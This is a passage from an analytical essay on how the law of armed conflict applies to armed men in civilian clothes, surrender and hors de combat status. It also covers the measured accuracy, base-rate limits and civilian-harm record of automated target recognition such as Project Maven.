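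The exception in Article 51 causes most of the difficulty with armed men in ordinary clothes. Heller (2023) summarises the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) guidance on it in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. To count as taking a direct part in hostilities, a civilian's act must reach a certain threshold of harm, cause that harm directly, and serve one side of the conflict against the other. His feelings about it don't matter. Firing at troops and delivering ammunition to soldiers at the front both count. Wood adds that a lookout, or someone who calls in mortar fire by mobile phone, can also be taking a direct part, although a camera might show only a man standing still or making a call.

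The exception is also limited in time. A herder who shot at a patrol yesterday and is minding goats today is protected again, unless he has joined an armed group. The ICRC's view is that forces may attack a member of such a group between fights if his continuous function is to fight. Lawyers disagree on this point, and a camera cannot show whether a man has that function.

Article 41 protects people who should be recognised as hors de combat, so a crew can't excuse itself just by saying it failed to notice. But courts judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, under what is known as the Rendulic rule, after a German general tried at Nuremberg. Wood infers that infantry clearing a trench must notice a helpless enemy even where a fast-jet pilot could not. He places remote fighters in general closer to the pilot. But by his own reasoning, a crew whose drone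 hovers a few metres above a wounded man should have a duty closer to the infantry's, because it can see almost as much.

### Doubt in American policy

The United States used to reject the idea that people in a war zone should be presumed civilian. In the 2015 edition of its *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon cited the doubt rules in Articles 50 and 52 but asserted that customary law contains no such presumption, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of commentaries from the Lieber Institute at West Point. The Pentagon argued that fighters might exploit a presumption by hiding among civilians, which would put more civilians in danger.

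In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position and now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives. The Lieber Institute notes that this presumption is only the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgement. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in its announcement that the new text made the requirements for protecting civilians clearer. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls the change a well-meant mistake that could endanger civilians and troops.

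The presumption means that the crew needs some reason to think the man at the junction is a fighter, and a lack of evidence that he is a civilian doesn't count as one. A rifle would be weak evidence in a district where most herders carry one, and stronger evidence where hardly any civilians do. The American wording still doesn't define how much information is enough, so two commanders could disagree about whether a rifle and an intercepted call had overcome the presumption.

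Wood argues that a crew can assume everyone is a civilian and still attack those it sees fighting. This answers the concern that Article 50, read strictly, might rule out almost every attack on people without uniforms, since some doubt nearly always remains. He accepts that when there is no fighting, neither people nor machines will usually be able to tell fighters from civilians, and that the attacker often has to hold fire until somebody commits a hostile act.

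### Recognising a surrender

A soldier who signals surrender stops being a lawful target and becomes a protected person, but someone has to recognise the signal. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) asks whether an autonomous weapon could recognise such a signal. He means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Sparrow, a philosopher, discusses only the ethics, and he assumes for the sake of argument that such weapons can already tell military objects from civilian ones.

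1. It is wrong to attack people who have clearly signalled surrender.
2. The signals vary between countries and types of unit, and the two sides may understand them differently. So recognising surrender means recognising an intention.
3. Some surrenders are feigned, so the observer must also tell real intentions from false ones.
4. Machines are poor at reading intentions and will probably remain so for decades.
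5. Autonomous weapons will therefore fail to recognise many surrenders, and using them in many settings is ethically doubtful.

In one example, Sparrow suggests that a machine might find enemy troops by looking for a heat source the size of a body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This rule would also pick out the guard, the herder, and even a soldier who had just laid his rifle at his feet and raised his hands, because the rifle would still be within half a metre of him.

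Heller replies that to recognise surrender, a machine only has to recognise certain outward acts, not the intention behind them. The law protects someone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and there are only a few accepted ways to do so. A soldier lays down his weapon and raises his hands, or waves a white flag. A ship stops firing and lowers its flag. A soldier who privately wants to give up but keeps shooting may still be attacked, while one who raises his hands is protected even if the enemy suspects a trick.

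Heller also disputes the premise about feigned surrender. Armies have faked surrender for centuries, and he argues that the practice would have died out if people were good at seeing through it. Someone faking surrender hides his intent, so a human soldier has to infer it from an action, such as reaching for a gun. Heller sees no reason why a machine couldn't spot that action as quickly. A machine could also wait longer before responding, because it has no life to lose.

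Heller has the stronger legal argument, because Article 41 depends on what a person expresses. He is less convincing when he treats recognising that expression as an ordinary recognition task. Both he and Wood say that some existing weapons can recognise raised hands, but neither reports an error rate for smoke, darkness or long range. The signals Heller lists developed for the naked eye, and some show up poorly on sensors. At 2.9 km, an arm covers less than two pixels of the drone camera in the earlier example. A white flag is even less use at night, because the cloth may blend into the background in a thermal image.

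Sparrow offers three possible standards for how reliable the machine must be, without choosing between them. The machine might have to match what soldiers actually achieve, including the careless ones, or match soldiers who take every reasonable care, or be nearly perfect, on the grounds that a person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all. Heller's comparison with real soldiers would answer Sparrow only under the first standard, which is the least demanding.

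### Surrendering to a drone

In the war in Ukraine, Russian soldiers have surrendered to drones with no Ukrainian soldier in sight. In late 2022 "I Want to Live", a Ukrainian government hotline for Russian soldiers, published instructions for surrendering to a drone. Ukrainian drone footage from May 2023, near Bakhmut, shows a Russian soldier in a trench gesturing to the drone above him that he wants to stop. The crew sent him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he followed it to the Ukrainian lines. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots, and that the Russians had held up a sign saying they wanted to surrender.

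These cases support each side on a different point. The soldier near Bakhmut had to improvise, and the crew had to work out what he meant. As Sparrow would expect, a program built to recognise only raised hands and white flags might have missed him, and probably the sign too. But the published instructions show that armies can agree on signals in advance, which makes recognition much more like the task Heller describes.

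People were flying these drones and watching the video, so the cases don't test whether a machine would have recognised the surrenders. They also can't be used to estimate how often attempts to surrender to a drone succeed, because crews tend to publish footage of surrenders they accepted, and people who were killed after gesturing to a drone may not appear in any footage.

Sparrow also worried that a machine couldn't take prisoners. A soldier might raise his hands until the weapon flew away, then pick up his rifle again, perhaps lawfully if nobody came for him. Armies that expected this might treat every surrender to a machine as a trick. Near Bakhmut, the crew avoided the problem by leading the man to people who could take him into custody. A weapon that explodes on hitting its target cannot lead a surrendering soldier into custody, though it could leave him alone.

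### Armed but out of the fight

Umbrello and Wood (2021) argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that a man may also be hors de combat while he is healthy, armed and not surrendering. They start from the part of Article 41 that protects a person "in the power of an adverse Party". According to the ICRC's commentary, this can include a defenceless enemy who has not laid down his weapons.

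Their main example is an imaginary encounter in the 1991 Gulf War. American and allied tanks come across a platoon of Iraqi infantry in the desert. The Iraqis have only rifles, which can't hurt a tank, and as far as the tank crews can tell, they have no radio to call for help. Umbrello and Wood argue that because these men can't affect the fighting, they are out of it, and the crews may not simply kill them. The answer changes if the tanks are escorting soldiers on foot, because the Iraqis could shoot those soldiers. Whether a person is out of the fight therefore depends on what both sides can do to each other. As autonomous weapons become harder to hurt, more enemy soldiers will be powerless against them, and each type of weapon will need its own standard for when to hold fire.

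An obvious objection is that armies lawfully bomb troops who have no defence against bombs, including soldiers on a train far from the front. Umbrello and Wood admit they have no direct response, but argue that the law is already inconsistent because it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in barracks.

Wood has since rejected the argument's premise. In his 2026 article, he writes that the ICRC's reading is arguably wrong because nobody is truly defenceless until they are a prisoner or incapacitated. Anyone else can choose to go on fighting, however hopelessly, and an unarmed person can still kill. This view is closer to how armies behave, but it leaves very little difference between being in the enemy's power and being a prisoner.

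Even on the 2021 view, few people would gain protection. Umbrello and Wood say that the argument fails if the tank crews are at all unsure that the Iraqis are powerless, and a camera can't rule out a radio under a coat. The man at the junction may be unable to damage a drone several kilometres away, but if he is a fighter he can shoot at soldiers elsewhere, so he does not count as out of combat on either view.

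### Sensor patterns in place of legal categories

A machine can react only to what its sensors measure, and *Target profiles* (2019), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, builds its argument on this. A target profile is the pattern of sensor data that triggers a weapon. For an anti-personnel mine it might be any weight above 10 kg, and for an anti-vehicle mine any weight above 150 kg. The anti-personnel mine is designed for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat weighing more than 10 kg would also set it off.

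The argument has two branches. One is about accuracy.

1. A profile has to use something measurable, such as weight, heat or shape, in place of the intended target.
2. Being a combatant is not measurable in this way, and it can change while the person looks the same.
3. So a profile for combatants will also match people whom nobody may attack.
4. A commander can use such a weapon lawfully only if he knows what else in the area will match the profile.

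The other argument is moral, and would apply even if the profile were perfectly accurate. Article 36 holds that killing people, including soldiers, because they match a pattern of data treats them as objects, so it wants to ban weapons that target people this way. For other weapons, it proposes that commanders understand the profile and limit where and how long the weapon operates.

Article 36 also considers a popular remedy, giving the weapon profiles of things it must not hit, such as ambulances. It objects that this reverses the legal presumption that everyone is a civilian unless there is evidence against them. A weapon that relied on a list of protected signs would spare only people who display one, and the herder has no emblem to wear. The list could still be a useful extra safeguard if the weapon also needed positive evidence before attacking anyone.

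Suchman (2016), an anthropologist who has studied how people use machines since the 1980s, reaches a similar conclusion in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*. She argues that soldiers can follow the rule of distinction only if they understand the situation they are in, and the rule doesn't tell them how to do that. A machine's designers, she says, must specify exactly which conditions should lead to which action, but nobody can specify what a civilian is, since the Protocol defines civilians essentially as people who are not combatants. She concludes that weapons that choose human targets for themselves could probably not comply with the law, and she puts the burden of proof on those who say they could.

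Suchman's claim about exact specification is now her weakest, because image software learns categories from examples and no programmer has to write a definition of a herder. She anticipated this objection and replied that learning systems still depend on data in a fixed format. Article 36's paper offers a stronger reply. Software that has learned from examples may mistake one thing for another because of features no person would notice, so a commander can't easily predict whom it will attack by mistake. Learning also requires correctly labelled examples, so someone would have to know which of the armed men in thousands of training videos were fighters, and militaries have often been wrong about that.

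### Whether the weapon itself has to discriminate

In a 2026 article, Wood argues that the law binds the people who attack. He says many objections to autonomous weapons wrongly assume that the weapon itself must be able to tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Rifles and bombs can't discriminate, so soldiers have to use them in ways that do. The same applies to an autonomous weapon, which only carries out a process that somebody started. A commander should consider what the weapon does reliably and what it gets wrong, then decide whether it can lawfully be used in a particular place.

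Wood tests this on an imaginary enemy command centre in a city, with between five and ten civilians working inside. He assumes the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker could drop a bomb that would kill everyone in the building, or send a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone would probably mistake a few mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, and kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that the drone is lawful if the bomb is, and that the attacker must choose the drone because the law requires him to minimise harm to civilians.

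A critic might object that the drone aims at the cleaner, while the bomb kills her incidentally. Wood replies that no one has broken the law at any point, because the commander directed both weapons at the command centre and the drone, which isn't an agent, can't break the law. His conclusion is hard to reject if a bomb really is the alternative, since the cleaner is more likely to survive the drone.

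The example helps less with the man at the junction. In the city, people had established that the building was a military objective before launch, and the drone merely spared some of those inside. On the road there is no command centre, so the man is the only target, and somebody has to decide whether he is a lawful one. Wood's argument shows that the weapon need not make this decision, but then a person must either make it before launch or confine the weapon to places and times where no one like the herder will be present.

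Sparrow had already accepted that if we can reasonably hold the person who launches the weapon responsible for checking whether a target has surrendered, the weapon's own limits may be no obstacle. His doubts are greatest about weapons that loiter for a long time and choose among many targets. A missile that reaches a tank 20 seconds after launch leaves the enemy crew little time to surrender. If a weapon circles for six hours, people below it can surrender, be wounded or go home without the commander who launched it knowing. Article 36 similarly asks for limits on duration and area, and Wood also says that a weapon without such limits could be a grave danger. So part of the disagreement is about how long a commander's judgement remains reliable. Wood's argument about who bears legal responsibility does not resolve Article 36's moral objection.

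### Whether people do any better

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller dispute that human soldiers can make these judgements reliably, which critics of autonomous weapons usually assume. They cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. They also cite a finding that misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. Heat, noise, lost sleep and fear make soldiers worse at identifying what they see. In one experiment, people holding a gun were more likely to see a gun in someone else's hands.

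They propose comparing people and machines one mental task at a time. In one of their two scenarios, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. An attacker has to recognise that their clothes are not uniforms, that they wear no badge of an armed group, that they are cutting grass and not digging positions, and that the sickles are not rifles. In the other, an attacker has to recognise that an object is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that it is carrying supplies for civilian construction and not ammunition.

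Most of these tasks involve recognising objects and actions, and a machine that doesn't tire or panic could well do that better than a frightened soldier. Heller cites commercial software that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into 1,000 categories with about 95% accuracy, which he says is roughly what people manage. Those photographs are clear, so we can infer little from that figure about how well software would recognise uniforms in a grainy thermal image. Image software has improved a great deal since 2023, which makes the prediction about these tasks more plausible now.

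The last task in the truck scenario, working out where the cement is going, differs from the others because it requires information from outside the image. A truck taking cement to a clinic looks the same as one taking it to a bunker, to both a person and a machine. A machine might have an advantage if it could search more records than a person, but it would then depend on those records being correct, as Maven did at Minab.

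Trabucco and Heller say that nobody has compared the overall performance of people and machines, and they call for research that does. They don't claim to have shown that machines would do better. The friendly-fire figures show that people make many mistakes but include no results for machines. A fair test would give people and machines the same video and background information, and would include plenty of armed people who turned out not to be fighters. It should also count how often each declined to decide, which may be the right answer for the man at the junction.

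### The second strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. The first strike left two men alive on the wreckage. Another strike killed them, bringing the death toll to 11. In December, senior members of Congress watched the video in private and gave opposite accounts of what it meant.

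Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, described two people in distress on a destroyed vessel, with no way of getting anywhere. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, described two men trying to turn over a boat full of drugs to stay in the fight. The White House said that Admiral Frank Bradley, who ordered the second strike, had acted within his authority and the law.

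Neither disputed that the picture showed two men and a wrecked boat. They disagreed slightly about what the men were doing and much more about their legal status. Additional Protocol I defines the shipwrecked as people in peril at sea who refrain from any act of hostility, and the law of war prohibits attacking them. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order.

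To conclude that the second strike was lawful, one has to accept each of the following.

1. The United States was in an armed conflict with the smugglers.
2. The men were fighters in that conflict, or moving drugs amounted to taking a direct part in it.
3. By trying to turn the boat over, they were continuing to fight and not trying to survive.

The video is evidence only about the last of these, and it is weak evidence, because a man might try to right the hull either to save the cargo or to avoid drowning. As in Kabul, watching more closely adds little.

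The first of the three claims is also in dispute. The administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) treats the boat strikes as law-enforcement operations, in which officers may use lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. Suspicion of smuggling is not enough. Human Rights Watch counts at least 221 people killed in nearly a year of such strikes in the Caribbean and the Pacific, and says the killings amount to extrajudicial executions. If Human Rights Watch is right, the first strike was unlawful too, and what the two men were trying to do with the hull makes no legal difference.

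## What automated target recognition does and where it fails

The members of Congress who watched the boat video disagreed about what two men were doing and whether the law protected them. Target recognition software rarely addresses either question. It draws a box on a picture, labels what is in the box and gives the label a score. What happens between that score and an attack depends on people's choices, some of them made long before anyone takes the picture.

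### From labelled pictures to a nominated target

*Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) distinguishes aided recognition, in which software marks a picture and a person decides, from fully automatic recognition, as in a missile that finds its target without help in the last part of its flight. Many older programs compared parts of an image with stored templates of vehicles. Current ones mostly learn from examples.

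1. Labelling. People go through thousands of images, draw a box round each object of interest and name its class, such as "truck" or "person". They set some of the images aside for testing.
2. Training. A program compares the software's boxes with the human ones and adjusts the software's internal numbers to reduce the difference, over and over, until the boxes stop improving.
3. Detection. Given a new image, the trained software, called a detector, outputs a set of boxes. Each has a class and a score between 0 and 1, such as "truck, 0.83".
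4. Threshold. Boxes below a chosen score disappear. Ratches reports that developers of most military systems in his day started from the number of false alarms that users would tolerate and set the threshold to match.
5. Tracking. Software links boxes in successive video frames into a single path. At 30 frames a second, a detector that draws one false box per thousand frames would draw 108 in an hour. Most random ones vanish if the software ignores any box that lasts less than a second, but a bush shaped like a crouching man keeps its box.
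6. Fusion. The software combines the track with other data, such as radar returns, intercepted signals and database records. More than 179 data feeds now flow into Maven Smart System, according to GZERO Media (2026).
7. Nomination. The object appears on a map or a list as a possible target, with coordinates, for a person to accept or reject.

### What the score means

A label of "truck, 0.83" means an 83% chance that the object is a truck only if somebody has checked, on pictures like the ones now in use, that about 83 of every 100 boxes with this score contain trucks. Engineers call such a score calibrated. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence, according to Military Times. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

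A score that is calibrated in testing can also mislead in use, because the chance that it is right depends on how common the object is. Suppose a detector scores pickups on whether they have a machine gun mounted on the back. Half the pickups in the test images have one, and a score of 0.9 is right nine times out of ten. Pickups with guns are therefore nine times as likely as other pickups to get that score. On a road where only 10 pickups in 1,000 have a gun, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by nine gives 9 to 99, so the same score now means a chance of about 8%.

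Even a perfect confidence score applies only to the label on the box, such as "rifle". Six of the 20 men carrying rifles past the road junction in the earlier example were fighters, so even if a detector identifies every rifle with complete certainty, the chance that a given man is a fighter is still 30%. Developers could train a detector on a class called "lawful target", but the labels would record only what the labellers believed about the people in old pictures.

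### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass a sensor and 10 are hostile. Suppose also, generously, that software can detect hostile vehicles with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average it flags 9 of the 10 hostile vehicles and 49.5 of the other 990. The share of alerts that are right is

9 / (9 + 49.5) = 15%.

A vendor could truthfully call this system 95% accurate, since it classifies about 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, but software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

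The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Hit rate rises to 100% | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 100 of the 1,000 vehicles are hostile | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| A second, independent sensor must agree | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |

Cutting false alarms improves the alerts far more than finding every hostile vehicle, which barely helps. Adding a second sensor helps most, but only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Two cameras pointed at the same farmer's pickup will tend to make the same mistake, so the result will be closer to 15% than to 77%. Data feeds that draw on the same outdated record have the same weakness, as at Minab.

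### What makes a detector fail

A detector works best on images that resemble those it was trained on. Weather and recent use change how a vehicle looks in infrared, and each new background adds objects that the software can mistake for targets. Nobody can collect images of every combination, so developers choose a sample, and Ratches describes frequent arguments with government evaluators over whether the sample is good enough. He adds that outside researchers had to develop their software on images of civilian vehicles on American highways because military imagery is usually classified.

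Artificial images are a cheap way to fill the gaps, but testing on them can give misleading results. In tests that Ratches describes, detectors found about the same share of targets in simulated scenes as in real ones, but their false-alarm rates were very different. He suggests that the simulated backgrounds contained different confusing objects from the real ones. A developer who tested only on simulated scenes could therefore estimate the share of targets found fairly well but badly misjudge how many alerts would be false.

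Camouflage makes a detector miss targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. Decoys make a detector report false targets. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise in late 2020, American troops used an algorithm and commercial satellite images to find an inflatable tank in the open and passed its location to a Marine missile unit, according to C4ISRNET. Finding it was a success in the exercise, but in a war an enemy might put out inflatable tanks to attract missiles.

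Images of small or partly hidden objects give the software little information. In the Democracy Now! interview *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson said that an object in drone video might cover as few as three pixels. Practised human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, but Project Maven's early algorithms could not. In one early case, Microsoft found finer classes too hard to distinguish and reduced the list to two, people and vehicles. This makes the software's task easier and probably improves its score, but the programme had wanted to distinguish men, women and children, and the label "person" doesn't show whether someone is a child.

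A detector can only use the class names on its list, so one trained on tanks, cars and trucks has to call an ambulance a truck or leave it unmarked. Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question in ordinary words, don't need a fixed list, and an operator could ask one whether a vehicle might be an ambulance. But their answers, however confident, need the same checking as a detector's scores. Finding out how often such a model is right about thermal images from a drone requires testing it on that kind of image.

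Wrong training labels cause the failure that is hardest to notice. If developers trained software on the Uruzgan video and used the crew's words as labels, the software would learn to label people loading a pickup as armed men. Testing would not expose this if the test labels came from the same crew. If one in ten objects labelled "rifle" were really a shovel, software that reproduced every label would score 100%, but a tenth of the objects it called rifles would be shovels. Developers can avoid this by filming objects they have put in place themselves, as the Army did for its vehicle-recognition training. But if the films show few backgrounds, the software may rely on the backgrounds instead of the objects, as soldiers sometimes seem to.

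### Maven's history and its measured accuracy

In 2011 Ratches judged recognition software too unreliable for all but a few military uses, though he noted that most of the evidence was classified. But he also cited a measurement in which people using the software acquired targets about ten times faster than people working without it.

Project Maven began in April 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project, describes the demonstration that won over a deputy defence secretary. For $120,000, a startup had trained a model to put a white dot on drone video whenever a particular object appeared. By the end of the year the software was in Somalia, where special operations troops found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them make some use of it, and during one raid it marked a person hiding in bushes whom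 no human screener had noticed. More than half of its detections were still wrong.

Maven spread to over 60 sites in 2018. Google decided not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir's platform, Maven Smart System, eventually became the main way to view the results. From 2022 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to pass the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine, about 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Manson told Democracy Now! that the algorithms improved during this work, and that in one case Ukrainian forces hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans identified it. These counts don't measure how many of the locations were right.

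The name Maven can refer to the recognition algorithms, which several companies have supplied, or to the platform, which also displays targets that people entered from old databases. The accuracy figures in the table are for recognition. Some of the earliest come from Manson's book, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's investigation.

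| Date | What the figure describes | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First models, from 2017 | Maven's detection accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Early use | Share of Maven's detections that were right | Less than half | Kraus |
| 2021 | Experimental Air Force system, separate from Maven | About 25% | Military Times |
| Published in 2024 | Maven's correct identifications overall | About 60% | Military Times |
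| Published in 2024 | Human analysts' correct identifications | 84% | Military Times |
| Published in 2024 | Maven in adverse conditions, such as bad weather | Below 30% | Military Times |

The 2024 figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published. They are the table's best public comparison of Maven with people, but Military Times gives no false-alarm rate for either, so we can't calculate from them what share of alerts was correct. The figures are also at least two years old, and the algorithms used over Iran in 2026 may have been better.

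Software that is worse than people overall can still find objects they miss, as the man in the bushes shows. If 84% for analysts and 60% for software are hit rates, analysts miss 16 of every 100 objects. If the software's misses are unrelated to theirs, it would find about 10 of those 16, bringing the total to 94. The gain would probably be smaller because both are likely to miss many of the same small or half-hidden objects, and the software would add its own false alarms.

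### Barisha, 26 October 2019

American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi (2026) in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. The software's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

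Helicopters hit the van, killing two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and maiming their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat said the three were farm labourers who had been working at an olive press. He told the American broadcaster NPR that his friends were driving him home through Barisha because it was the shortest route, and that they knew nothing of the raid (Michigan Public, 2023). He also said there were no weapons in the van, and relatives said the cousins had run a van service (Michigan Public, 2020).

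The US military rejected this account. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said a few days later that the van had "displayed hostile intent" and come towards American forces. According to WFDD, the Pentagon concluded in 2020 that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots as they approached the troops.

NPR later sued for the military's assessment and obtained a redacted copy. According to Truthout, it shows that troops fired the warning shots only seconds before the helicopters opened fire. KWIT (2023) reported that the pilot thought he saw explosions from the van, which could have meant it was carrying weapons, but that the Pentagon could not confirm what caused them. In the same broadcast, Larry Lewis, a researcher on civilian harm, called the attack a misidentification. The Pentagon opened a second review but, according to Shabibi, never released the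 results.

On either account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Barisha would count as a hit in a test of vehicle detection, and a better score on that test would not prevent a similar attack. If Barakat is telling the truth, people made the mistake afterwards, when they took a van approaching the raid for an attack on it. They had reason to worry, since fighters might well have come to help al-Baghdadi. Early detection could have given the troops time to stop the van or warn it off from a distance. But the men in it had only seconds to react to the warning shots, so any time the software gained did not give them longer to respond.

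The men might have died even without Maven's detection. The van was heading towards soldiers and helicopter crews, who could have noticed it a moment later and fired anyway.

### The case that recognition software reduces harm

Supporters of Maven argue that soldiers kill the wrong people because they miss things, and that software misses less. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who claimed that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone video sooner. The military did not use Maven in that strike. Another team member, who saw Americans attack their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". Palantir also calls its technology critical to protecting civilians, according to Bot Mutiny.

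The Kabul claim is plausible for the last minutes, when a detector that marked every visible person in the courtyard might have raised the alarm sooner. Recognition software would have helped little in the eight hours before that, because the analysts had recognised the objects correctly but misjudged what they meant.

The same team member also told Manson that the machine "can't be worse than a human". The 2024 figures contradict this as a general claim, since human analysts did better than Maven. Software might still do better at particular tasks, such as spotting a friendly vehicle's markings or watching the edge of the frame for hours without tiring. People could also set a low threshold for detecting civilians and a high one for detecting fighters. It makes sense to tolerate many more false detections of children than of rifles, because wrongly detecting a child delays an attack, while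 wrongly detecting a rifle may start one.

Software may make attacks more frequent even if it makes each one safer. In an Army demonstration, 20 soldiers using AI matched the workload of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. GZERO Media reports that adding language models raised the number of targets Maven could process in a day from around 1,000 to 5,000. If the number of attacks doubles, the average harm from each has to fall by half to keep total harm the same.

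That calculation leaves out what the extra attacks achieve. They might shorten a war or replace artillery fire that would have killed more people. Kraus concludes that the net effect of automation on civilian deaths is unclear.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis in which Shabibi looked for such an effect. According to Manson, in December 2017 Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. Shabibi compared the strikes Airwars attributes to the United States in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the numbers, and deaths per strike can be calculated from them.

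| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

About 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The change in risk per strike could be chance. Roughly nine strikes harmed civilians in the earlier period and a little over 30 in the later one. If the risk had stayed the same, a gap that wide would appear about one time in five.

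A before-and-after comparison includes the effects of everything else that changed around the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. The earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven.

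The date Maven arrived doesn't reliably separate strikes made with it from strikes made without it, because the operators disconnected the software soon afterward. Some strikes in the "after" column probably had no help from Maven, and only the Pentagon could say which. According to the investigation, establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". Its finding of no evidence that Maven reduced harm is fair, but these numbers could not have shown a reduction either. If Maven had prevented 20 deaths while the looser rules caused 74 more, the table would look the same.

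The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars compiles its database from official statements, news reports, social media and military documents obtained by journalists, according to The Intercept (2020). Hiiraan Online carried a warning that Airwars' broad criteria can lead it to attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. An archived copy of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting incidents that the military has confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as fair. The two minimums in the table add up to 104 for four years, more than the archived minimum for the whole campaign. Shabibi may therefore have included weaker reports or used a later version of the database.

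US forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths over the whole campaign, according to the same archived page. That figure may well be too low. In 2018, US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia and found two credible, according to The Intercept (2019). The Intercept also reported signs that the command may count every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant.

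A better test would compare strikes with and without the software in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. That requires a record of which strikes used it. When Airwars and The Independent asked about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in an American airstrike in Iraq in February 2024, a military spokesperson claimed there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had contributed to specific strikes, according to Airwars (2026). At the time, a senior American official had said that the strikes used AI targeting.

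## What happens when a person checks a machine's identification

Armed forces that use recognition software usually have a person accept or reject the identifications it proposes. This check only helps if the person can tell which ones are right. People can fail at this by trusting the software too much or too little.

### Following the machine and ignoring it

Automation bias means following a machine's output when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. In an error of commission, the software labels a shovel a rifle and the reviewer agrees, although the blade is visible. In an error of omission, the software marks nothing, so the reviewer doesn't look closely and misses a child at the edge of the frame. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 that involved the Patriot air-defence system and killed three people. The system's automated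 tracking and friend-or-foe equipment failed, and the crews normally left the system on its automatic settings.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when it is right. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes two older experiments that found it. In one, Dzindolet and colleagues asked people whether photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. The participants were less accurate than the software advising them but still preferred their own answers. In the other, Dietvorst and colleagues found that a forecasting mistake reduced people's trust more when they saw an algorithm make it than when they saw a human make it.

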